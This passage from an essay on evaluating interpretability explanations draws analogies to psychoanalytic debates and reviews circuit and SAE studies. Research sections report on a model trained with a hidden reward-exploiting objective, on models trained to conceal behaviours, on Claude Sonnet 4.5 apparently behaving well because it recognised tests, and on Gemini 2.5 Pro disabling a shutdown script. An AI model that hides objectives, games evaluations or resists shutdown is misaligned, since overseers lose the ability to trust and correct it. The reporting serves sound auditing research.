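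A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it is active on texts similar to the ones known to activate it. Researchers who read only the activating texts cannot estimate this, because they never see the similar texts that the feature misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 short passages that activated a feature and asked for ten more like them. They estimated each feature's sensitivity as the share of the ten new passages that activated it.

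They did not give the language model a label for the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically written label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The team sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 features for which they could find enough examples and that usually still responded to shortened versions of them. This filter may favour simpler features. Most of the remaining features scored well. But of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on the usual automatic test, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

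In a sample of only ten texts, a feature that really responds to 70% of similar texts would score 50% or lower about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may be better than they look. Chance probably doesn't explain most of the 23.

Another possibility is that the language model wrote poor imitations. To check, the team showed human judges 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real examples and texts written for other features, without telling them which were which. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. The new texts also shared long runs of words with the examples slightly less often than the examples did with one another, so they were not copies.

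A label can therefore correctly describe every passage on a researcher's list and still predict badly. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" is inactive on algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature is active. Tian and colleagues also found that, across seven types of SAE, average sensitivity fell as the SAEs grew wider.

The test cannot detect whether a feature is also active on unrelated text. And because it does not use labels, a high score does not confirm any particular label. To test the label "legal language", the language model would have to write text from those two words, without seeing the examples. A failure could then be due to either the label or the feature.

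### Forecasting a failure

Lee and colleagues hope that researchers will one day find faults in a model's internals before anyone sees them in its behaviour. In their hypothetical example, nobody has yet thought of gender bias in machine translation. A researcher notices that the features for professions and for gender overlap, and writes test sentences about female doctors. Lee and colleagues add that researchers would first have to choose a measure of overlap, since different measures predict different failures. They assess four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, and rate none above "maybe" for predictive power.

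In 2021, for example, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found a neuron in CLIP that responded both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. This suggested that dollar signs alone might cause CLIP to misclassify an image, and when they wrote some across a photograph of a dog, CLIP classified the photograph as a piggy bank. Someone who knew only that CLIP could read text in images might have predicted that text would cause errors, but would have been less likely to predict which text would cause which error.

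Researchers more often predict when a known failure will happen again. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that carries out tasks on live websites. At each step the model receives a list of available actions, but it sometimes invents one. Asked to find a used Tesla, for example, it tried to type into a search box that was not there. The model invented 32.6% of its 2,071 actions across 300 episodes.

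The team trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On episodes not used in training, the probe reached an AUC of 0.80, which means it gives a random invented action a higher score than a random valid one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, steering 1,000 typical actions would correct about 277 and spoil about 47.

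The prediction did not carry over well to a prompt that represented the actions slightly differently, where the direction lost much of its steering effect. The direction evidently depended on the prompt's format as well as on whatever leads the model to invent actions. The team also tried to find the responsible components, but the best of their many interventions on attention heads and MLP layers corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Ready-made SAEs yielded no interpretable features that guided these decisions.

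The probe can predict when an invented action is likely, but it does not explain why. Aghzal and colleagues describe their results as a partial explanation. The probe may also have learned which kinds of page or task tend to lead to invented actions, which would help it predict them without revealing much about the model.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a network, so they have nothing to check their own explanations against. One solution is to train a model to have a particular objective and ask colleagues who do not know the objective to find it.

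In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues predicted behaviour that nobody had yet observed. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that rates answers in place of a person. Marks and colleagues taught a language model about a list of supposed flaws in reward models, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The language model also exploited flaws on the list that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It therefore seemed to have a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

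Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and the methods that worked included SAEs, searches of the data and conversations designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams could use the data to check a suspicion against the model's past, much as the Rat Man could ask his mother about his own, though Marks and colleagues do not make this comparison. Their access to the data also makes it hard to say how much of their success was due to interpretability. Four teams and one model are also a small sample.

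In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published a larger test, AuditBench. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users to flatter them. The models were also trained not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator examined them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most effective tools had other language models write varied prompts for the model being investigated.

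An interpretability method that finds a planted objective has passed a real test, because it could have failed and the organisers knew the answer. But it has an advantage over thorough questioning of the model only if it does better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uncovered a hidden objective with a natural language autoencoder, and their result needs the same comparison. Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training on a single behaviour may leave stronger traces than an objective that develops gradually in ordinary training.

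### Setting the threshold first

Predictions about networks are often a matter of degree, so a researcher who sees the result first can usually find a threshold that it passes. Advance registration means writing down the prediction and its threshold before seeing the result. Freud did something similar in an 1895 reply to his critics where, as Von Eckardt notes, he stated what finding he would accept as refuting his hypothesis about anxiety neurosis. She also cites the philosopher Michael Martin, who distinguished whether a theory's supporters will say what evidence would count against it from whether they will accept such evidence when it arrives. Registration makes researchers specify that evidence in advance, so others can see whether they accept it.

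In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann trained a network with 104,448 parameters to track nested brackets, and set four numerical tests for an explanation of it. The paper is a useful example because the tests' thresholds worked in some respects and not in others.

| What the explanation had to match | Threshold | Result on the network it explains |
|---|---|---|
| The network's output probabilities | Average divergence below 0.0001 | Failed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
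| The network's weights | Largest squared difference below 0.001 | Passed by construction |
| The effect of patching each part | Correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured effects | Passed by mathematical identity |
| The damage from ablating each part | Correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured damage | Passed by mathematical identity |

The near miss on the first test is informative. McCann could easily have called it a close match if there had been no threshold.

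The three passes do not test the explanation, because McCann changed the method during the project. McCann had planned to write out an algorithm independently and compare the network with it, but instead derived the algorithm from the network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. McCann also dropped attribution patching, whose estimates ran opposite to the measured effects in three of five networks. Its replacement is mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effect, apart from small approximation errors. McCann discloses all of this and tells readers not to treat the passes as evidence about the mechanism. The thresholds stayed fixed while what they measured changed, so a registration needs to specify the method as well as the threshold.

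The last three tests were meaningful when McCann applied the explanation to networks trained from other random seeds, but the explanation failed them. Correlations that should have exceeded 0.99 were between 0.52 and 0.69. An SAE trained on one network also reconstructed another network's activations less accurately than always guessing the average would have.

McCann then proposed that the networks compute the same function, but with their internal coordinates randomly rotated relative to one another. After a single rotation, the SAE's reconstruction score on the second network came within 0.025 of its score on the first. McCann devised this explanation after seeing the bracket networks' results, but it also had implications for other models, which McCann tested on nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70m. A random rotation of 512 coordinates should be about √(2 × 512), or 32, away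 from no rotation, and the measured distance agreed to within 0.1%. Nobody has yet repeated the test on a model with 10 billion parameters or more.

### A sample prediction record

The table gives an invented record for the feature labelled "legal language". The researcher would date the record and send it to a colleague before running the network on any of the passages.

| Entry | What the researcher writes |
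|---|---|
| Claim | The feature is active on legal text, and the network uses it to process legal text |
| Inputs | 200 passages from leases, statutes and judgments, and 200 non-legal passages, including 50 from software manuals. A colleague who has not seen the feature's activations chooses them from collections that played no part in writing the label |
| Measurement | The feature counts as active if it exceeds 5% of its highest known value anywhere in the passage. Ablation replaces it with its average value |
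| Threshold | Active on at least 180 legal and at most 10 non-legal passages. Ablation increases prediction error on legal passages at least three times as much as on the others |
| Rival | "Formal instructions", which predicts activity on at least 30 of the 50 passages from software manuals |
| Result that would sink the claim | Active on fewer than 160 legal passages or more than 20 non-legal ones, or ablation does no more harm to legal passages than to the others |
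| Excuses allowed | Later layers compensated for the ablation, but only if recordings of those layers show it. Nobody may reclassify a passage after seeing the activations |

The thresholds for passing and failing differ because of sampling error. A feature that is active on 90% of all legal passages would be active on fewer than 180 in a sample of 200 nearly half the time, but almost never on fewer than 160. A result between the thresholds leaves the question open, and the researcher should collect new passages without changing the label.

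The record includes software manuals because the label and its rival make different predictions about them. The last entry lists auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, the researcher can still blame one of these assumptions, but must support that explanation with a measurement named beforehand.

### Good predictions from a wrong mechanism

An explanation can predict well and still be wrong about the mechanism. In their own field, Biderman and colleagues regard predictive success as a necessary sign of understanding but not a sufficient one. For example, developers can forecast a large model's prediction error quite accurately from its size and the computing power used to train it, by extending a curve through earlier results, without knowing why the curve has that shape.

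More predictions of the same kind do not solve the problem, as the one-node circuits in the two-pathway network showed.

Cartwright describes a decongestant containing a chemical that makes people sleepy and an equally strong stimulant, so people who take it are no sleepier than people who don't. Either the chemical has no effect on sleep, or two effects cancel out. Both explanations predict the same result for everyone who takes the product as sold, but different results for people who take a version without the stimulant. Cartwright uses the example against Grünbaum's condition for causal relevance, because the chemical causes sleepiness even though people who take the product are sleepy no more often than people who don't.

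Predictions about new interventions are therefore the best defence against this objection, especially if they concern the intermediate steps as well as the final output. More than one explanation may still fit the results, as the XOR network showed. The researcher can then look for an experiment for which these explanations predict different results, and register the predictions before running it. If nobody can find such an experiment, the researcher may claim to predict the network's behaviour, but not to know which of the mechanisms produces it.

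## Whether an interpretation can do without a test

Some defenders of psychoanalysis reply that an interpretation need not predict anything, because it is about meaning and no experiment bears on it. Others accept that it is about causes but think our everyday understanding of people already supports it. Interpretability researchers can argue, more practically, that an interpretation is worth having if it suggests an experiment or helps someone fix a model.

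### Meaning instead of causes

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur conceded much of the critics' case. Trotter (2016), in *The Debate Between Grünbaum and Ricœur*, quotes him as saying that the attack on psychoanalysis "seems unanswerable" as long as we count it among the observational sciences. Ricoeur therefore denied that it belongs there. His early argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Analysts learn about a patient's unconscious only from what the patient says.
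2. They want to know what events mean to the patient, and a fantasy can matter as much as something that happened.
3. People find out what something means by interpreting it, as historians and readers do, and not by observing and counting.
4. Motives are not causes.
5. So the standards for testing causal claims do not apply to an analyst's interpretations.

The second premise has some force. If a woman says her father's silence at dinner meant contempt, an analyst who wants to know how she experienced those dinners learns little from hearing that he had a toothache. Ricoeur's own example is weaker. He says it was not clinically relevant whether the childhood scenes behind Freud's early theory of hysteria had really happened. But Freud gave up that theory partly because it required more real abuse than he could believe had occurred, so whether the scenes had happened evidently mattered to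 him.

Grünbaum replies that this view confuses two senses of "meaning". When a paediatrician says that a child's spots mean measles, the spots are evidence of what caused them. When three rings of a bell mean that the bus is full, the driver is using the bell to tell people something. A symptom has meaning in the first sense, because Freud held that an unconscious motive had produced it, and he counted motives as causes. Anyone who explains what a person did by citing a motive is making a causal claim, and needs evidence that the motive made a difference.

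Ricoeur later accepted part of this. Twelve years after *Freud and Philosophy* appeared, he wrote that psychoanalysis reveals "motives that are causes", and that a patient's life story should include causal explanations. Trotter thinks this weakens Grünbaum's criticism. The change answers the charge that Ricoeur kept motives and causes apart, but it also brings back the question of what evidence shows that a particular motive caused a particular symptom. Trotter also cites the philosopher Adrian Johnston, who argues that even patients who invent all their dreams reveal their unconscious through their choice of lies. This is also a causal claim, because it means that hidden wishes determine which lies a patient tells.

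The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepted that psychoanalysis deals with causes but thought they were of a special kind. In Von Eckardt's reconstruction, he argues that people apply a natural science by using causal laws, whereas therapy works by "overcoming causal connections themselves", because patients who understand what has been driving them are no longer driven by it. He concludes that psychoanalysis is a form of self-reflection, which frees people from constraints they had unknowingly imposed on themselves.

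Grünbaum answers with a metal bar. A bar of length *L*₀ that warms by Δ*T* grows by

Δ*L* = αΔ*T*·*L*₀,

where α depends on the metal. A one-metre steel bar that warms by 50 °C grows by about 0.6 mm, and when it cools the extra length disappears. Cooling removes the effect but does not abolish the law, which is the reason cooling works. In the same way, if a neurosis cannot persist without repression, then lifting the repression ends the neurosis because of that causal connection. Habermas also assumes that insight is what frees the patient, which is one of the claims that psychoanalysts have not tested against placebo.

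### Narrative truth

The psychoanalyst Donald Spence was willing to give up claims about the patient's past. The online encyclopedia entry *Donald Spence*, from No Subject, describes his distinction between historical truth, or accuracy about what happened, and narrative truth, the truth of a coherent and meaningful account of a life. Spence thought that the facts of a patient's past are nearly impossible to establish, and that a good account can help whether or not it is accurate. If he was right on both points, an analyst who insists on accuracy is seeking something out of reach that the patient doesn't need.

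Others went further. In a 1994 essay in Partisan Review, Louis Sass quotes the French analyst Serge Viderman, who wanted analysts to create meanings instead of looking for them in early experience, and Richard Geha, who called the psychoanalytic enterprise "totally fictional".

Sass (1994) objects that even if an interpretation can work without being true, it may work only if the patient believes it. Spence suggests that patients need only suspend disbelief, as readers of a novel do, but he never says whether analysts should tell patients that the interpretation is probably inaccurate. Sass doubts that analysts could keep this secret and thinks it would be wrong to try.

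Analysts could help settle this disagreement by telling some patients that the account they arrive at is a plausible story, telling others that it is probably what happened, and comparing how the two groups fare. Spence no longer has to show that a childhood event caused the symptom, but he still claims that constructing the story relieves it. Because some patients would have recovered without a story, that claim also depends on comparing groups of patients.

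### The exchange between Nagel and Grünbaum

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (not the Ernest Nagel who found Freud's formulations too loose) defended psychoanalysis without denying that it makes causal claims. In May 1994 he reviewed books by Richard Wollheim and Paul Robinson, both critics of Grünbaum. That August The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Grünbaum with Nagel's answer. Nagel argues that:

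1. In everyday life we usually find the causes of people's actions by working out how the actions made sense from their point of view.
2. Countless simple cases confirm this method, because it lets us predict and influence what people do.
3. We may therefore also use it for single events that nobody can repeat.
4. Freud extended it to conduct that had seemed senseless, by adding thoughts and wishes of which the person is unaware.
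5. So we already have good reason to accept some psychoanalytic explanations, before anyone does the experiments.

On this view, individual explanations support general theories such as repression, not the other way round. "Interpretation reveals causation," Nagel writes, "because that's the kind of system a human being is."

Nagel's example is an elderly man who fell asleep whenever stock market reports came on the radio. The man had inherited money, had mixed feelings about it, and lived as a private scholar on the fringes of academic life. A psychiatrist told him that the sleeping probably expressed difficult feelings about his father. The man then remembered that more than fifty years earlier his father had told him to listen to such reports. For Nagel, the memory fits like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle.

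Grünbaum suggests that the man was just bored. He adds that the psychiatrist's remark may have prompted the memory, and that Nagel does not say whether the man stopped falling asleep. Nagel retorts that if the man had stopped, Grünbaum would have attributed that to suggestion too. The complaint is fair, because a critic who can invoke suggestion whatever happens is doing what Popper accused analysts of doing. But there were simple ways to find out more. If the man stayed awake through equally dull reports on grain prices, boredom would be a poor explanation. If a brother or sister remembered the father's instruction, it would be less likely that the psychiatrist had prompted a false memory.

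Nagel and Grünbaum also disagree about a young man who forgot the Latin word *aliquis* while quoting Virgil. Freud attributed the lapse to the man's fear that his mistress was pregnant. Nagel thinks nobody could confirm this statistically. Grünbaum replies that Nagel overlooks Freud's general hypothesis that unpleasant motives cause slips, which researchers could test on many people.

In *Does Freudian Theory Resolve "The Paradoxes of Irrationality"?* (1998), Grünbaum adds that the explanation lacks the usual form of an explanation by reasons. Someone who wants a drink goes to the kitchen because he believes there is water there. No evidence suggests that the young man believed, even unconsciously, that forgetting a word would stop his mistress being pregnant. Nagel could reply that common sense also recognises effects that serve no purpose, as when worried people forget appointments. But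 that pattern would explain only why the man forgot something, and it gives much less support to the chain of associations by which Freud explained why he forgot that particular word.

Grünbaum's best objection is probably to ask whose intuition should decide. Later schools of psychoanalysis rejected many of Freud's central claims, and their members find their own explanations just as natural. Nagel says he lacks the experience to judge between them. He could reply that his argument concerns individual cases, but the analysts in Seitz's group disagreed about those too.

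Two other letters show that some of the evidence Nagel was prepared to wait for already existed. The psychologist Alison Gopnik cited research on what young children believe about thinking that did not support Wollheim's claim that they picture thoughts as food or faeces. The psychoanalyst Howard Shevrin thought that Nagel had conceded too much by doubting that experiments were needed. His team had chosen words that analysts linked to the unconscious causes of patients' phobias. They showed the patients these words both too briefly to notice and for long enough to read. The patients' brain responses grouped the words together only when the patients had not consciously seen them. Shevrin inferred that some defence separates the words once they become conscious. Someone else might explain the difference without a defence, but Shevrin's hypothesis could have failed the test.

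### What Wollheim conceded

Wollheim was more willing than Nagel to talk about testing. He thought that analysts could test some hypotheses during treatment, and he faulted Grünbaum for neglecting the mechanisms that Freud placed between a repressed wish and a symptom. But he also wrote that such tests have to assume general principles about symptom formation, defence and development. He said of these principles that "the hope must be that eventually tests will be devised", presumably outside the clinic.

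Grünbaum takes this as conceding his main point. He quotes the philosopher Edward Erwin, who says that if clinical tests depend on principles with no independent support, the clinical evidence is weak at best. That seems right, although relying on assumptions is not a fault in itself. Astronomers who test a theory of planetary motion rely on optics to interpret what they see through a telescope, but other people have tested optics without looking at planets. Wollheim could only hope that someone would test the mechanisms of defence independently too.

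### Looking for hypotheses

Exploratory work looks for a hypothesis, while confirmatory work tests one on evidence that did not suggest it. An analyst's sessions and a researcher's list of top-ranked passages can both suggest good ideas, and researchers should not have to register a prediction before they look at a neuron. A problem arises only when people present the material that gave them an idea as evidence that the idea is true.

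In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind described how it tries to avoid this. Researchers can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. They must then drop the project unless they find a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Predicting what an intervention will do also counts as a proxy task.

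One project that the team supervised began with SAE features that seemed to distinguish the people and things a model could recall facts about from those it couldn't. At first, this description was only a label. The researchers then gave it causal support by steering the model with these features, which could make it invent answers where it would otherwise have answered "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to easy questions.

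Google DeepMind lets researchers choose the task after they have the idea. This is harmless if they don't yet know how the test will turn out. If they try many tests and report only the one that worked, they have the same problem as someone who tries 20 labels on one feature. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic relies even more on open-ended exploration and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Google DeepMind considers the team unusually successful, but attributes this partly to its good judgement and its early access to new models, which few other researchers have.

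### Judging interpretability by its results

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers) that the results of mechanistic interpretability did not justify the investment. He lists methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. In one case, researchers spent months tracing a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the parts they had identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks also argues that because a model's weights can fill terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of the detail, including the unusual cases in which a model is most likely to be dangerous.

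The argument from size is a strong objection to a short, complete explanation, but a weaker one to a short answer to a single question. For example, CLIP has neurons that respond to both images and words, which explains why a paper label can make it misclassify an apple but leaves nearly everything else about it unexplained. Hendrycks prefers to study directions spread over many neurons, and claims about those directions need the same tests.

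In August 2025, Potts defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He pointed out that people built these networks and that they are closed, deterministic systems, which should make them easier to understand than living things. Interpretability has also improved models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysis to find an image classifier that outperformed its rivals. But Potts could not name a comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem in its behaviour and solved it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals helped.

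A better candidate appeared later that year. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misconduct rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The intervention exposed a weakness in the tests, but it did not measure how the model behaves in ordinary use. Google DeepMind warns that steering can have side effects, and some directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave worse. The researchers could not choose the direction that produced the most misconduct, because that would have decided the result in advance.

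### When usefulness is a test

A practical result tests an explanation if the explanation predicts success at a definite task, a simpler method provides a baseline, and failure is possible. Google DeepMind's work on SAEs eventually met these conditions. For much of 2024 the team judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations from few features, but it later concluded that this had taught it little. It learned more by testing a prediction that probes built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, which they mostly did not. SAEs also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The team then made SAE research a lower priority, though it still values SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

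Success is harder to interpret, because a false theory can recommend something that works. People who blamed malaria on bad air drained swamps, and the disease declined because mosquitoes breed in swamps. But their theory would have given them no reason to cover a clean-smelling water tank, where mosquitoes also breed. Concluding that the theory was true because the drainage worked would repeat the tally argument's inference from a patient's cure to the truth of the analyst's interpretation.

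Google DeepMind's researchers came close to the same mistake in their study of shutdown. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even after they asked it to allow the shutdown. They concluded from its written reasoning that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. We would expect this from a confused model, but also from one that prefers to finish its work and gives way only to an explicit order. The new instruction solved the problem in that setting without showing which explanation was right. A test in which finishing the task conflicts less obviously with following the instructions might distinguish the two.

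A task can also stop measuring what researchers care about once they start optimising for it. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay from 2026, argues that such scores inevitably displace understanding, and that researchers have to choose between the two. But some measurable tasks also test understanding, such as finding a model's hidden objective or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a given behaviour.

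### Where a story is enough

An interpretation needs no test when nobody relies on it as an account of causes. A coherent story may make it easier for a patient to talk about her life, and a researcher may need only a hunch about which neuron to ablate next. An engineer can also act on a doubtful explanation if the repair is easy to check and undo, although the engineer then knows only that the repair works.

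Narrative truth, the coherence of a story, is not enough once someone uses the story to settle a question of fact. If a patient relies on such a story to accuse a parent of abuse that never happened, its coherence does not excuse the harm. Developers likewise need more than a coherent explanation of a model's refusals if they use it to predict how the model will respond to requests that nobody has tried.

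Establishing that a model is safe is harder still, because it depends on what investigators did not find. Suppose an interpretability tool raises an alarm on 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. An alarm multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.6/0.05, or 12, and investigators can then look for the fault. The absence of an alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, so odds of 1 to 10 fall to about 1 to 24. A tool can therefore be very useful for finding faults but provide little reassurance when it finds none.

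In practice nobody knows the 60% figure. Researchers can estimate it by planting faults, but the estimate may not hold for faults that arise in ordinary training. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would for now rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those behavioural tests to fail eventually.

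## How published circuit explanations fared when others checked them

Few explanations of a language model have had as many outside checks as the one in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". This is the two-name task in which Makelov and colleagues later found their misleading direction.

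### The proposed circuit

According to Wang and colleagues, the network in effect follows three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

They attribute these steps to attention heads. An attention head computes how much each earlier token matters to the current one and copies information from them accordingly. The circuit uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, in seven groups.

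| Group | Heads | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to find the first "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the result to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
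| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

The team found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends along chosen connections. They then tested some of the heads' functions separately. For instance, they calculated what a name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

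The team was surprised to find backup heads. When it removed all three name movers, the circuit's lead for the correct name fell by only 5%, because these other heads had started to copy the name. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any one of them except the first, but not after losing all the later ones together.

### What the authors tested and what failed

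Wang and colleagues measured performance by *F*, the average amount by which the correct name's logit exceeded the wrong name's. In the full network *M*, *F* was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They set three criteria for a circuit *C* and tested it by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names.

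**Faithfulness** requires *F*(*C*) to be close to *F*(*M*). The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the lead.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the network to stay alike when both lose the same heads. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit,

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. This exposes a missing backup, such as *B* in the two-pathway network if the proposed circuit is only {*A*}. The differences were small when the team chose *K* at random or removed a whole group. When they searched for the worst *K*, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the network's entire lead.

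**Minimality** requires every head to matter, at least when certain other heads have been removed. Each head passed, but removing some of them changed the lead by only about 1% of its normal value.

The team also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads. It came within 0.1 of the network's lead, which made it more faithful than the full circuit, so the 87% figure alone gives little reason to prefer 26 heads to 13. The simpler circuit did much worse on the easier completeness tests, but the two did about equally badly on the hardest one. With unusual candor, the team concedes that its circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

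Another test used the explanation to predict a failure. If the network relies on detecting the repeated name, a second "Mary" should cause errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the network preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. The increase in errors supports the explanation, but its size does not fit it well. The three steps would drop both names and leave nothing to output, yet the network still preferred the right name about three times in four.

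### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured the same circuit's faithfulness while varying details of the test. Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit performed better than the full network, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

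The score depended partly on whether researchers ablated heads or connections. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit, which matches the description more closely, the median score was well over 100%. Replacing activations with ones from another prompt lowered the score, compared with replacing them with an average.

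A circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the network's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. Averaging the leads first gives the circuit 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave their circuit substantially higher scores too. Results also varied so widely between prompts that readers can infer little about any one prompt from a good average.

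Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation, because the choice partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their average over sentences with three names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to explain only which name the network picks. Setting activations to zero removes that information, so the circuit also has to explain why the network outputs a name at all. In a tiny network compiled from a known program, they again found that the correct circuit depends on the ablation. One of the network's connections carries only word positions, which are the same for every input, so it belongs to the correct circuit when activations are set to zero but not when they are replaced with activations from another prompt.

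These results narrow the original claim but don't refute it. A more careful claim would be that when the next word should be a name, these heads largely account for the network's average preference between the two names in the prompt.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst cases instead of the average. They compared the circuit's output probabilities with the network's on a million pairs of prompts, in which the second prompt supplied the replacement activations. Their measure, KL divergence, is 0 when the probabilities are identical. It averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. For another published circuit, which completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, the figures were 2.09 and 5.31.

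Many of the prompts on which the name circuit performed worst involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit may become active on these prompts. They mixed prompts more freely than earlier tests had, pairing sentences that mentioned different places and objects, which probably made the test harder. The prompts contained only eight objects, so nobody knows how many other exceptions there are.

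### Prompts in which both names repeat

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) returned to prompts with extra "Marys", this time testing the circuit as well as the network. They used 200 prompts of each kind. The last column gives the lead after they added connections to the circuit.

| Prompt | Network's lead | Original circuit's lead | Extended circuit's lead |
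|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice, "John" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit kept 90% of the lead on the ordinary prompts, close to the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported. But on the altered prompts, where the three steps should fail, it did better than the network it was supposed to explain.

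Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. In the original prompts only "John" was repeated, so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". The test replaces everything carried by the missing connections with an average. The heads can then detect only the repeated "John", so the test in effect determines which name the circuit suppresses. In the intact network, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

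The team then searched for new circuits with the original method, path patching. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 more for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. This refutes the three steps as a general account of how the network handles such sentences, but supports the choice of heads. Finding the same heads with a different method would have been stronger support, since path patching may favour the same heads each time.

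In this case the claim did change. Nainani and colleagues call the S-inhibition heads "inhibition heads", because they can suppress either name. They also found that the network does better when "Mary" comes first, and that one previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name comes first. They cannot yet fully explain how the network chooses between two repeated names. Their revision makes at least one easily checked prediction, that a fourth "Mary" should add about ten connections.

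### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from networks compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained networks. Besides the name and year circuits, they included one that continues a repeated sequence (induction) and one that fills in variable names in the documentation of computer code (docstring). Three of the tests are strict:

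- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the full network on about half of the inputs, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way.
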